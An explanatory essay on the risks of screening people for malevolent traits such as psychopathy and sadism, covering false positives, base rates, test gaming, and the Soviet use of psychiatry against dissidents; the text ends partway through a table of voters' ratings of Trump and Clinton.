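# The risks of misuse and error in screening people for malevolent traits

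## The screening proposal and the harms its authors listed

Screening for malevolence means testing people for traits such as callousness, manipulativeness and sadism before they gain positions of great power. Psychologists already measure these traits, mostly with questionnaires and interviews, and much of what they know about psychopaths comes from studies of prisoners. In April 2020, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann published *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. They proposed tests that are hard to cheat, which institutions could use to keep dangerous people from becoming heads of government or chief executives, or from controlling powerful technology. They wrote as longtermists, meaning that they give great weight to effects on the far future. They also briefly listed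 ways in which their proposal could go wrong.

Althaus and Baumann begin with Hitler, Mao and Stalin. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler ordered his men to hang the plotters of the 1944 assassination attempt with piano wire and to film them dying. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved the film and had it shown over and over. Althaus and Baumann see similar traits in Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and several other dictators. They suspect that such people are unusually common among business, military and political leaders, since some of the traits make people want power and may help them get it. They worry most that such a leader could make his rule permanent if he had obedient artificial intelligence and could copy his mind onto a computer so that he never died.

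The historical argument is weaker than its anecdotes suggest, and the authors concede several problems with it. Historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. Political instability and extremist ideology could explain much of the killing, and the authors think ideology has plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than any leader's personality. They reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm, so the individual leader seems to matter. They add that tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability, while hardly anyone works on malevolence. That is a reason to put additional effort into personality, but it isn't evidence of how much personality matters. The authors also call the evidence linking malevolent leaders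 to wider risks, such as great-power war, "fairly weak".

### What counts as malevolence

The 2020 essay calls people "malevolent" if they show clear signs of at least some highly elevated dark traits, but it gives no one-line definition. A follow-up post from October 2024, *What is malevolence?*, defines malevolence as a "tendency to disvalue (or to fail to value) others' well-being". Both pieces treat it as a matter of degree. Plenty of people flatter their bosses or enjoy a political opponent's minor mishap, but very few would enjoy watching torture. Because a continuum has no natural dividing line, anyone running a screening programme would have to choose a cut-off. Labels such as "psychopath" and "narcissist" already depend on fairly arbitrary cut-off scores.

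The traits in question are the Dark Tetrad, four overlapping tendencies that psychologists usually study together. Machiavellianism is the habit of manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth. Narcissism combines an inflated sense of one's own importance with a need for admiration and a lack of empathy. Psychopathy involves boldness, callousness, impulsiveness, an absence of guilt, and antisocial behaviour that can include violent crime. Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering. (Older research used a Dark Triad, which leaves sadism out.)

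People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. To explain this pattern, the psychologist Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a general factor underlies all the dark traits, much as intelligence researchers propose one behind performance on mental tests. They call it the Dark Factor, or D, and describe it as a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, even at others' expense, while holding beliefs that justify doing so. Their shortest questionnaire has 16 statements, such as "It is hard for me to see someone suffering", which respondents rate on a five-point scale of agreement. It is convenient for research but has an obvious flaw as a way to screen candidates for high office, because any candidate can see which answer to give. D also does not fully capture any single dark trait, so *What is malevolence?* recommends studying the separate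 traits as well.

### The people who escape diagnosis

Robert Hare developed the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which a trained assessor uses to score a person, usually an offender, on 20 items in two groups. Factor 1 covers callous and manipulative traits, such as cruelty, grandiosity and lack of guilt. Factor 2 covers impulsive and antisocial traits, including reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals.

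Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous profile is probably a high score on Factor 1 with a low score on Factor 2. A callous person who can plan, wait and control their temper may end up running a ministry, while an equally callous but impulsive one gets into fights, commits crimes and ends up in prison. An assessor who adds both groups of items into one total will rank the first person below the second. *Reimagining malevolence*, a later primer, makes a similar point about current instruments in general, which pick out the people whose harmfulness is most conspicuous. These need not be the people who do the most harm. Critics also fault the PCL-R for relying too heavily on criminal behaviour.

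Callous and impulsive traits tend to occur together, which *What is malevolence?* calls "somewhat reassuring" because recklessness is a poor way to win and keep power. It would be useful to know how many people combine callousness with good self-control, but this is very hard to find out.

The difficulty follows from the essay's central claim about detection, that the most dangerous people tend to go undiagnosed. Doctors diagnose psychopathy or a related disorder when someone is in serious trouble or when a court or another authority forces them into treatment. A malevolent person with good impulse control and decent mental health has no reason to see a therapist, will rarely be convicted, and has a strong incentive to act kind. Many dictators presented themselves, often successfully, as selfless visionaries.

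This claim is plausible, but it rests mostly on reasoning about how diagnosis works. The authors support it partly with a podcast remark by the psychology journalist Kaja Perina, who observed that researchers study psychopaths in prison and so have to guess about the successful ones. Data on people who evade detection are bound to be scarce. The claim is also hard to refute, since failing to find such people is what we would expect if it were true.

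There is slightly better historical evidence on whether ordinary judgment can fill the gap. Chamberlain trusted Hitler's sincerity for far too long. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements. The authors fairly add that statesmen may say such things for diplomatic reasons.

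### Tests that a clever liar could not beat

If dangerous people hide their traits, a useful test has to work on someone who is trying to fool it. Althaus and Baumann call for "manipulation-proof" measures, meaning tests that are hard to fake. Most existing measures of dark traits don't meet this standard, because a smart person can fool a questionnaire or an interviewer by lying.

Ratings by colleagues and former associates are harder to fake. Employers already collect similar ratings in 360-degree assessments, in which superiors, peers and subordinates all rate the same person. But a malevolent person may have charmed the raters, and may bribe or manipulate them into lying, so the authors expected such ratings to help without solving the problem. In footnotes, they mention two other options. They thought a thorough background check, perhaps by private investigators, was promising. They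 were less optimistic about performance tests that conceal which trait they measure, because the few that exist seemed, on a cursory reading of the literature, to measure it poorly.

Measures of the brain and body looked most resistant to faking. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and fMRI tracks changes in blood flow inside it. Either might reveal that a person feels pleasure, or no distress, at the sight of a human or an animal in pain. The essay did not investigate this in detail and suggested starting with a systematic literature review. It also noted that researchers need known examples to learn to recognise a malevolent brain, and that the available examples are diagnosed psychopaths, who by the essay's own account differ from the people the test is meant to catch. Correcting for that bias would require another way of finding undiagnosed malevolent people,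 which researchers lack.

Harris took up the proposal four years later in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* (2024) and listed pupil measurements and the startle reflex among the methods to review. No manipulation-proof measure of malevolence exists yet.

Many contemporaries already suspected Hitler, but the authors argue that a reliable test could have turned such suspicion into common knowledge, which is something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Private suspicion of Hitler or Stalin never reached that point. Accusers had no objective evidence, so admirers could dismiss the charge as slander, and making it invited reprisals. A trusted test result would have prevented that kind of dispute by acting as "an objective arbiter of good intentions", much as experiments settle questions of fact in science. For hiring, the authors compare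 the test to a security clearance, in which investigators interview former spouses and neighbours, review psychiatric records and sometimes use a polygraph.

This argument requires a valid test, a strong norm that leaders take it, and public trust in the result. The essay is mainly about validity, but public trust is at least as delicate, because a government willing to falsify results would gain a great deal from a test that everyone believes. It is also hard to see who would have made Stalin take the test, since, according to the essay, malevolent people are helped to power by instability and the absence of the rule of law.

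Their expectations were fairly modest, and they thought the measures would be worth having even if only a few companies or government departments adopted them. They thought interest had been so low because the research is difficult and expensive, some firms and parties benefit from ruthless leaders, and most people overrate their ability to spot a bad character. Others have since described in more detail who might be screened. *Risks from malevolent actors*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests "non-malevolence" as a possible condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful new technologies. Harris would include civil servants, staff at leading AI laboratories and staff at effective altruist organisations, with tests at hiring, before promotion or during reviews. An employer could treat the result as one piece of information among several or reject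 anyone above a fixed score, and the risks to someone with an inaccurate result would be very different in each case.

### Selection before birth

The essay also contains a more speculative proposal about embryo selection, separate from vetting office-holders. The authors cite estimates that genes account for roughly 30 to 50 percent of the variation in adult personality. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already choose among several embryos. In future they might pass over any embryo with an extreme polygenic score for dark traits, which is a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The authors mention the 99th percentile as a possible threshold. They were concerned above all with people of extraordinary intelligence, whom later genetic technologies might produce and who would probably gain outsized influence.

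The essay does not advocate genetic enhancement as such, but says that if it happens, selecting against malevolence seems important. Its advice on how hard to push for such selection is mixed. It suggests persuading sperm banks to screen donors for dark traits and show the results to prospective mothers, but shortly afterwards it calls public advocacy of genetic selection against malevolence premature.

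### The harms the essay names

The harms of testing get three short paragraphs, under the heading "Potential misuse and negative consequences". The dangers of genetic selection have a passage of their own. Together they come to this:

- Governments might falsely brand political opponents as psychopaths.
- Tests might discriminate unfairly, because they judge people on innate characteristics that they cannot change and leave aside how they have actually behaved. The authors answer that existing selection procedures also favour innate traits such as intelligence.
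- Acceptance of malevolence tests might lead to personality testing in general, which, the authors say, "some believe could have negative consequences". They do not spell those out.
- Any imperfect test will make errors in both directions. A false positive is a person whom the test flags as highly malevolent and who is not. A false negative is a highly malevolent person whom the test clears. The essay does not estimate how common either would be.
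- Genetic selection might serve a regime that wants to breed out rebelliousness, or help a dominant class to entrench itself. It might also remove traits that are useful in moderation, such as a degree of narcissism in an entrepreneur, and it could increase inequality or lead people to dehumanise one another.

The discussion of brain measures includes another concern, not on the list, about the ethics of judging people by their brain scans when one could look at their conduct instead.

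The essay's main text never uses the terms "Goodhart" or "stigma", though both fit the proposal easily. A Goodhart effect is the loss of a measure's accuracy once people have a reason to aim at the score. Althaus and Baumann do discuss gaming, but as a defect of present-day questionnaires that better tests would cure. They do not list it among the harms of screening, or consider how a test that worked in the laboratory might become less accurate once careers depended on it. Their point about discrimination concerns the unfairness of excluding someone for an innate trait, but not the stigma that would follow the person into jobs and friendships that have nothing to do with power. *What is malevolence?* does use the word "stigma", and the worry there is partly practical. If a dark trait marks someone as irredeemable, people become reluctant to suspect it in others or admit it in themselves,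 and more of the dangerous cases go undetected.

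## False positives, missed cases and gaming

The frequency of the errors that Althaus and Baumann warned about would depend on three numbers. The base rate is the share of the tested group who have the trait at the level of concern. Sensitivity is the share of those people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it clears.

Anyone deciding what to do about a flagged candidate wants a fourth number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who really have the trait. With p for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

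PPV = (p × Se) / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

The share of flagged people who have the trait is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, correct and false. When a trait is rare, almost everyone who takes the test lacks it, so even a low error rate among them produces many false flags.

### A thousand candidates

Suppose that 1,000 candidates take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which is generous for a test that nobody has yet built. The nearest available base rates are for psychopathy. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples totalling 11,497 people. It estimated a prevalence of 1.2% from studies that used the PCL-R or its shorter version, 4.5% across all instruments, and 12.9% in samples from certain workplaces.

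| Base rate | Malevolent candidates | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (PCL-R) | 12 | 11 | 99 | 10% |
| 4.5% (all instruments) | 45 | 41 | 96 | 30% |
| 12.9% (some professional groups) | 129 | 116 | 87 | 57% |

At the lowest base rate, nine out of ten people the test flags are not malevolent, even though it classifies 90% of all test-takers correctly. At the highest base rate, most of the people it flags are malevolent, but it misses about 13 malevolent people instead of one.

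American security agencies have faced a harder version of this problem with the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies, and assumes a more accurate polygraph than the research supported. If examiners set the threshold to catch 80% of the spies, they flag 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees, so about one flag in 200 is correct. If they set a stricter threshold to protect loyal employees, they flag only 39 of them but catch only 2 spies. The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly despite missing 8 of the 10 spies, so a high overall accuracy figure can mean little. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it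 to screen federal employees.

How hard it is to screen for malevolence depends on whom the test is meant to find. Psychopaths are more common on all the estimates above than spies at one in 1,000, so they should probably be easier to screen for. But people who would enjoy watching torture, or would kill old friends to keep power, must be much rarer than people who score above a clinical cut-off for psychopathy. If the test is meant to find those rarer people, the spy example may be the better guide.

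### Why the base rates are uncertain

The 95% confidence interval is zero to 3.7% for the 1.2% figure and 3.2% to 24.7% for the 12.9% figure. The second interval alone means the predictive value in the table's last row could be anywhere from about 23% to 75%. Prevalence in the individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%, far more variation than chance would produce.

The workplace figure is especially uncertain. Sanz-García and colleagues urge caution about it because it rests on three studies with 668 people in total: 203 American managers and executives, 261 purchasing and supply professionals in Australia, and 204 staff of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of them in low-level jobs. The Australian Psychological Society gives the rate among the supply professionals as 21%, the top of the range. That study's cut-off was one and a half standard deviations above the average. If scores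 follow a bell curve, about 7% of the reference population would exceed it, so part of the 21% reflects the choice of cut-off. Iowa State University (2018) reported that researchers there and at the University of Alabama had found only a weak relationship between psychopathy and leadership. People with psychopathic tendencies were "somewhat more likely to become leaders", and the researchers thought headlines about psychopathic chief executives were overblown.

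Prevalence estimates depend on the definition of psychopathy as much as on sampling. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) applied six definitions to questionnaires from 682 people. Psychology students had recruited the participants from their relatives and friends, so this was not a random sample either. The researchers put the prevalence at about 0.55%, or 1.65% for a milder, subclinical form. With a base rate of 0.55%, the predictive value of the 90% test falls below 5%.

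The measured rate of narcissism also depends on the definition. According to *What is malevolence?*, 6.2% of 43,093 American adults met one definition of narcissistic personality disorder, but only 1.0% met a stricter one that counted a symptom only if it caused distress or impairment. The stricter definition is arguably worse for screening, because it can miss narcissists whose traits cause them no trouble, and they are more likely to gain power.

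The true figures may also be higher. According to the post, self-reported rates are usually underestimates, because people hide these traits from researchers and from themselves. All of these figures count diagnoses or questionnaire scores, so they don't show how many people are callous but self-controlled.

### When candidates learn to pass

The calculations so far assume that candidates take the test unprepared. Once careers depend on the score they have every reason to prepare, and those who expect to fail have the most. That is how a Goodhart effect would begin. Suppose that malevolent candidates learn how to pass while everyone else takes the test as before. Specificity then stays at 90% and sensitivity falls. With 1,000 candidates and a base rate of 1.2%:

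| Sensitivity | Malevolent people flagged, out of 12 | PPV | Malevolent share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.8 | 9.9% | 0.13% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.6% | 1.3% |

In the last row, a flagged candidate is only half as likely to be malevolent as one drawn at random, because the flag mostly picks out decent people who didn't prepare. Those who pass are slightly more dangerous as a group than the original pool, so a pass gives false assurance. This reversal happens when sensitivity drops below the false-positive rate, which is 10% here.

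This result assumes that only dangerous candidates prepare for the test. If ordinary candidates also learned to pass and specificity rose to 99%, the predictive value at 5% sensitivity would be nearly 6%. The test would then flag about ten people in 1,000 and miss almost every dangerous one, which is useless but less perverse. Polygraph research only partly settles which outcome is more likely. The National Research Council found that some countermeasures apparently let liars appear truthful under some laboratory conditions, but it found no research on whether innocent people could use them to improve their chances of passing.

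A validation study could easily miss gaming, because volunteers with no job at stake have little reason to cheat. The people who still fail a well-known test are also likely to be careless, and by the 2020 essay's reasoning, careless people are less dangerous than those who prepare.

### What the existing measures can detect

Navas, Fernández-del-Río and Ramos-Villagrasa (2026), in *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, write that faking a questionnaire requires the ability to tell which answer looks good, a motive, and a format that leaves room to adjust one's answers. Job applicants usually have all three. An applicant who can't tell which answer looks best can now ask a chatbot, so questionnaires completed at home are probably even easier to fake.

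Navas and her co-authors tried to make faking harder by hiding the test inside a science-fiction game. The player is hired to work on a space base whose security is under threat, and chooses how to act as the story unfolds. Five of these choices make up the dark-personality score. Among 395 workers in Spain, the score was associated in the expected directions with honesty, a tendency to excuse one's own wrongdoing, and behaviour that harms an employer. They concede that it could predict such things better. They argue that people absorbed in a game think less about their image, which is plausible for the volunteers they recruited online but less so for someone who wants to run a ministry and knows that the game is part of the selection.

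Ratings by other people avoid the problem of self-description, but they agree only loosely with it. Lowman, Patrick and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits*, compared the questionnaires of 322 prisoners in Italy with ratings by their case managers on three components of psychopathy: boldness, disinhibition (roughly, poor impulse control) and meanness, which includes callousness. The standardised coefficients linking the two were 0.26 for boldness, 0.30 for disinhibition and 0.18 for meanness, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

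Earlier studies that Lowman and colleagues review found correlations from about 0.23 to 0.62:

- 0.36 to 0.54 between student roommates
- 0.32 between undergraduates and their peers
- 0.23 to 0.45 between forensic psychiatric patients and staff
- 0.31 to 0.62 in couples with a history of partner violence

A correlation of 0.23 means the two sets of ratings share only about 5% of their variation, and even a correlation of 0.62 means they share less than 40%.

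Low agreement doesn't show which source is wrong. Studies cited by Lowman and colleagues found that psychopathic people are generally able and willing to describe themselves accurately in confidential research. Adding the case managers' ratings to the questionnaires also improved predictions of several outcomes, such as behaviour in prison, although the same case managers had rated many of those outcomes. More worrying for screening, agreement was weakest on meanness. Lowman and colleagues suggest that observers notice aggression and defiance of authority, while the questionnaire also asks about a lack of sympathy. Colleagues would therefore see few signs that a polite person lacks sympathy.

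Physiological measures might detect the lack of feeling more directly. Clare Harris, a co-author of *What is malevolence?*, thinks the pupil deserves more study because the muscles that control its size are not under direct conscious control. Most people's pupils widen within two seconds of seeing something distressing. She cites a study of 82 men in secure psychiatric hospitals in the United Kingdom, in which the pupils of 25 men with high scores on the PCL-R's callous factor widened less at unpleasant images than those of 27 men with low scores. In a second study, of 73 male prisoners with histories of serious sexual or violent offences, researchers found weak correlations between self-reported meanness and smaller pupil responses to emotional material. Harris says both studies are too small to be useful on their own. Their participants were also patients and prisoners, whereas the test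 is meant for people who have stayed out of hospital and prison. She thinks some people may be able to change their pupil size indirectly, for instance by doing mental arithmetic, but doubts they could do it fast enough.

A pupil test could have the same problems as the polygraph. The National Research Council found that people can consciously alter every bodily response the polygraph records. It also cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react in ways that examiners expect of liars. A pupil test would need its own check for errors that affect some groups more than others.

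Screening can also use people's descriptions of themselves in their own words. *Validation of Two Short Personality Inventories Using Self-Descriptions in Natural Language* converted such descriptions into numerical representations of their meaning and compared these with questionnaire scores. The correlations were 0.19 for Machiavellianism and 0.35 for both narcissism and psychopathy. These are too weak for judging an individual, and a candidate can choose flattering adjectives as easily as flattering questionnaire answers.

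### Can several noisy tests make a good one?

William McAuliffe wrote his doctorate on how people's efforts to look good distort measures of prosocial and antisocial traits. He began it hoping that behavioural tasks and analysis of free text would help, and finished much more pessimistic. In a comment on Jamie Harris's 2024 post reviving the screening proposal, he objected that measures that are harder to game are also much noisier. An easily faked questionnaire may therefore still predict an individual's behaviour better, despite its bias. Collecting everything a person has ever written online, for example, might provide more signal, but he thought this invasion of privacy would conflict with the screeners' other goals.

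Clare Harris agreed with him about questionnaires. To deal with the noise, she proposed combining several hard-to-fake measures whose errors are unrelated, much as doctors learn more about epilepsy from EEG and fMRI together than from either alone. She also pointed out that there are few such posts, so an expensive procedure that could never work for ordinary hiring might still be worthwhile.

Statistically, she is right up to a point. At a base rate of 1.2%, a poor test that flags 70% of malevolent people and 30% of everyone else has a predictive value of under 3%. If screeners use three such tests with completely independent errors, and act only on candidates whom all three flag, the predictive value rises to about 13%, which is higher than that of the single 90% test in the first table. But this approach catches only about four of the twelve malevolent candidates.

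The requirement that the measures' errors be independent is hard to meet. Pupil size and the startle reflex, another measure on her list, both depend on how strongly someone reacts to unpleasant images. A decent person whose medication dulls emotional reactions might fail both, and a candidate who learned to control those reactions might pass both. Clare Harris said she didn't know whether measures with unrelated errors could be found. The National Research Council thought there were good theoretical reasons to expect combined screening to detect deception better, but it found no serious investigation of the idea. McAuliffe's objection therefore holds for the present tools, but it doesn't show that better ones are impossible.

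### When a flag is worth acting on

Jamie Harris thought that noisy, imperfect screening is probably better than none, and noted that institutions already screen people indirectly and haphazardly. Whether he is right depends on what happens to people who are flagged.

Let C be the harm from wrongly rejecting someone, L the harm from admitting a malevolent person, and PPV (positive predictive value) the probability that a flagged candidate is malevolent. Rejecting a flagged candidate has an expected harm of (1 − PPV) × C, and admitting the candidate has an expected harm of PPV × L. Rejection does less expected harm when PPV is greater than C/(C + L).

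A party leader choosing a minister from several able people loses little by passing over a good candidate, because the next one is nearly as good. If L is 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%. Even at the lowest base rate in the first table, the 90% test has a predictive value of about 10%, which is above that threshold. So Harris's claim can hold for a test that is wrong about nine out of ten of the people it flags, but it fails once gaming has cut the predictive value to 2.4%.

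Even an astronomically large L, which a longtermist might argue for, does not always justify acting on a flag. It pushes the threshold close to zero, but the formula assumes that the replacement is harmless. If the replacement has some probability r of being malevolent, rejection is worthwhile only if (PPV − r) × L is greater than (1 − PPV) × C. With a working test, r is about 0.13% and makes little difference. With the badly gamed test, the flagged candidate has a 0.6% chance of being malevolent and a replacement who passed has a 1.3% chance, so the left-hand side is negative and a larger L makes rejection worse.

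Screening has side effects that the formula leaves out. The National Research Council thought that polygraph tests might deter some wrongdoers and prompt confessions because people believe in them. It also warned that overconfidence in the tests could lead agencies to relax their other safeguards, and that false positives, or the fear of them, could drive skilled people away. If agencies used the polygraph at all, the council wanted them to investigate a failed test in detail and never decide someone's job on that result alone. Similarly, doctors often follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one. No such second test exists for malevolence, although a thorough background check might partly substitute for one.

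C is small only while the result is used for a single post. If every ministry and large company consulted the same score, one error could end a career. A public label is worse, since it follows the person into private life and is hard to retract. It also prevents less additional harm, because the person has already lost the powerful post. Suppose a wrong public label does 30 units of harm and a correct one prevents 10. The threshold is then 75%, above every predictive value in the first table, including the 57% for the highest-risk professions. The same result could therefore justify choosing a different minister but not announcing why. This is a problem for Althaus and Baumann's hope of turning private suspicion into common knowledge, which depends on making results public.

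## Persecution of dissidents and stigma

People can also deliberately make a test give a wrong result. Althaus and Baumann warned that governments might brand opponents as psychopaths, but they didn't explain how.

A government that wanted to use screening against dissidents could start with the definition of malevolence. If it means disregarding other people's well-being, an official can argue that anyone who organises strikes or leaks secrets shows contempt for the public. Because the trait is a matter of degree, whoever sets the cut-off also decides how many people fall above it. The government could also choose the examiners, and a candidate can't check how a state employee interprets a brain scan. Officials would control who sees the results, so they could publish an opponent's score and withhold the president's. They would also decide what happens to people who are flagged. At first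 they might only bar them from the cabinet, but later they could revoke their law licences or imprison them.

The more people trust a test to be objective, the more useful a forged result becomes, because an accusation that many would otherwise dismiss as abuse looks like a finding.

Suppose an honest test flags 90% of malevolent people and 10% of everyone else. A flag then multiplies the odds that someone is malevolent by nine. Now suppose the secret police forge flags for half of the opposition's candidates, whatever their character, and the other half take the honest test. Then 95% of the malevolent candidates and 55% of the others are flagged, so a flag multiplies the odds by only 1.7. At a base rate of 1.2%, the positive predictive value falls from about 10% to about 2%. Citizens who think the test is honest will still believe that a flag multiplies the odds by nine. A forged pass would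 be just as useful, since Stalin would have been even harder to oppose if he had held a certificate of good character.

### Sluggish schizophrenia

The best-documented precedent is Soviet psychiatry. Robert van Voren, who has campaigned against its abuses since the 1970s, traces the history in *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (2011). In one of the early cases under Stalin, the authorities held Konstantin Päts, the former president of Estonia, in a psychiatric hospital in Kazan, where doctors treated his claim to be its president as a symptom. The systematic use of psychiatry against dissidents began in the late 1950s and early 1960s. According to *Abuses of Law and Psychiatry in China*, Khrushchev and his successors had become uncomfortable with open repression, and a hospital looked gentler than a labour camp. Putting dissidents in psychiatric hospitals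 also made their cause look crazy.

The diagnosis used most against Soviet dissidents was "sluggish schizophrenia", which the Moscow psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky and his school developed. Snezhnevsky taught that schizophrenia could start with mild symptoms and worsen only later, so a patient might live an almost normal life. The symptoms could include "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance". Someone who kept calling for political change after a warning therefore met the description. Behaving sensibly did not rule out the diagnosis. In 1987 the psychiatrist Marat Vartanyan told a Soviet newspaper that such a patient might seem healthy, and even be cleverer than you, until you mentioned his favourite subject.

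Snezhnevsky and his followers also controlled most of the places where a colleague might have objected. Schacht (2023), in *„Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …“*, describes how Snezhnevsky's pupils held key posts in the health ministry and at the Serbsky Institute, the country's leading centre for forensic psychiatry. Snezhnevsky himself ran the main psychiatric journal for two decades. Soviet experts even altered the Russian edition of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which Soviet doctors trusted, so that those doctors would think sluggish schizophrenia had international approval.

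The procedure usually began with a criminal charge, such as anti-Soviet agitation or slandering the state. Investigators then sent the accused for a psychiatric examination, in many prominent cases at the Serbsky Institute. The institute's verdict was practically final, because doctors at lower institutions had to follow a diagnosis from a higher one. Many of those found ill went to Special Psychiatric Hospitals, often in former prisons.

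After General Pyotr Grigorenko was arrested in Tashkent, for example, a local professor examined him and found him sane. The authorities hurriedly flew him to Moscow, where the Serbsky Institute declared him mentally ill, and he spent 1970 to 1973 in a special hospital in Chernyakhovsk. In 2006 van Voren met a nurse who had worked there. She praised Grigorenko's intellect and manners, but had apparently never wondered why such a man was in her hospital.

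In principle, dissidents' psychiatric confinement had no fixed end. Tobin (2013), in *Political abuse of psychiatry in authoritarian systems*, points out that people see discharge as a medical decision, so the length of a stay is rarely disputed. In practice, the length seems to have followed the criminal code. The dissident psychiatrist Anatoly Koryagin examined 17 victims or potential victims and concluded that people accused of slandering the state usually stayed about three years, and those accused of anti-Soviet agitation seven or more. The maximum prison terms for the two offences were three and seven years.

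Nobody knows the total number of victims, but Van Voren is confident that it runs into the thousands. His organisation held details of more than a thousand, and in 1990 it published a dictionary naming 340 of these victims and over 250 psychiatrists. He thinks far more people spent shorter periods in hospital after quarrelling with local officials. In his 2010 overview, *Political abuse of psychiatry*, he estimates that about a third of Soviet political prisoners were held in psychiatric hospitals in the 1970s and 1980s.

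Many of the doctors probably believed their own diagnoses. In the 1990s the Ukrainian psychiatrist Ada Korotenko took part in a study of sixty former victims. She found that friends had signed the original diagnoses and realised that she could have made the same diagnoses herself. The leading figures had less excuse. One Serbsky psychiatrist said on Polish television in 2001 that the KGB expected obedience, and "we knew what they expected". Korotenko's experience is more worrying for screening, because it means a government can get the results it wants from honest examiners once it controls what they learn to look for.

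### The response abroad

Foreign psychiatrists were slow to act. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* (Kosenko and Steger, 2023) traces the dispute from 1971, when the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled copies of forensic reports to the West. The World Psychiatric Association met in Mexico City that year and made no statement. In October 1973, 13 Western psychiatrists visited the Serbsky, read six dissidents' files and took part in examining one man. They drew no firm conclusion, but Soviet propaganda claimed they had confirmed the diagnoses.

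The association finally condemned the Soviet abuses at its 1977 congress, where it also adopted the Declaration of Hawaii, an ethical code that forbids psychiatrists to use their profession to mistreat people. The Soviet society left under pressure in 1983 (Kosenko and Steger say 1982) and returned conditionally in 1989. Kosenko and Steger defend the delay, partly because Western doctors had little reliable information. That defense is fair to the individuals, but about twelve years still passed between the smuggled files and any serious penalty.

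An American delegation that visited the Soviet Union in 1989 found that diagnostic categories had been stretched to cover normal behaviour, which it called "hyperdiagnosis". Psychiatric News quotes a delegation member, William Carpenter, on a detainee who might have had a touch of grandiosity or might have had a future as "a charismatic political leader". A test for malevolent politicians would have to make much the same distinction.

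Human Rights Watch reported in 2002 that Chinese authorities were sending to mental hospitals some political protesters and members of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong whom they would earlier have simply jailed. It found virtually no public discussion in China of how the Soviet Union had used psychiatry against dissidents. The World Psychiatric Association took up the matter in Yokohama that August, and The Japan Times, in *Psychiatric abuse in China* (2002), called the response lukewarm.

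### Would a validated test be harder to abuse?

Sluggish schizophrenia was so loosely defined that no measurement could contradict the diagnosis. The problem became apparent in an international World Health Organization study of schizophrenia, when a computer program using a fixed procedure moved cases from Moscow into non-psychotic categories far more often than cases from any other country.

Some dissidents wanted more objective testing. The mathematician Leonid Plyushch asked for an examination that used objective methods and included a psychiatrist he or his wife trusted. By his account, Snezhnevsky replied that brain-wave recordings, tests and biochemistry proved nothing. A validated test with published scoring might have helped Plyushch if someone outside the state could repeat it.

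The Soviet case is strong evidence about motives and about how readily a profession can go along with a government, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a well-validated measure. Such a measure would make it harder to stretch the definition from one patient to the next. Officials could still move the cut-off, swap the recordings or announce a made-up score.

Genetic selection could be abused even more drastically. Althaus and Baumann describe a scenario in which a regime brands all rebellion and independence as "antisocial tendencies" and breeds them out, which could result in extreme totalitarianism. Psychologists already use "antisocial" for crime and rule-breaking, so the regime could easily extend the term to rebellion.

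Embryo screening could select against dissent even without intentional fraud. Geneticists need huge samples to link genetic variants to a trait, and the essay mentions criminal records as a possible proxy for malevolence, though it warns that using them could do great harm. In a country that prosecutes dissent, as the Soviet Union did under its laws against anti-Soviet agitation, a genetic score built on convictions would partly predict dissent. Nobody could appeal the rejection of an embryo the way an adult can seek a second opinion on a false diagnosis. This scenario is still remote. According to the essay, selection on personality is likely to be difficult, and a government would have to wait a generation for results when it can already use the police to enforce obedience.

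### Partisan labels and hired experts

Free elections and independent courts remove the worst of these dangers, but they don't stop people from seeing psychopathy in others when it suits them. The 2020 essay itself says that people are too eager to view political opponents as malevolent and tend to overlook their own side's misdeeds.

Jose, Roseman and colleagues (2025), in *Voters' Attributions of Psychopathic Traits to Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton*, measured this. Just after Trump's inauguration in 2017 they recruited 313 voters online and asked them to rate both candidates on 17 items adapted from the PCL-R. They repeated the survey with 297 other voters in February 2020, after Trump's first impeachment trial. The average ratings, from 1 (never shows the trait) to 5 (very often), were:

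| Voters | Trump, 2017 | Clinton, 2017 | Trump, 2020 | Clinton, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton voters | 4.24 | 2.08 | 4.37 | 2.12 |
| Trump voters | 2.79 | 3.37 | 2.97 | 3.43 |

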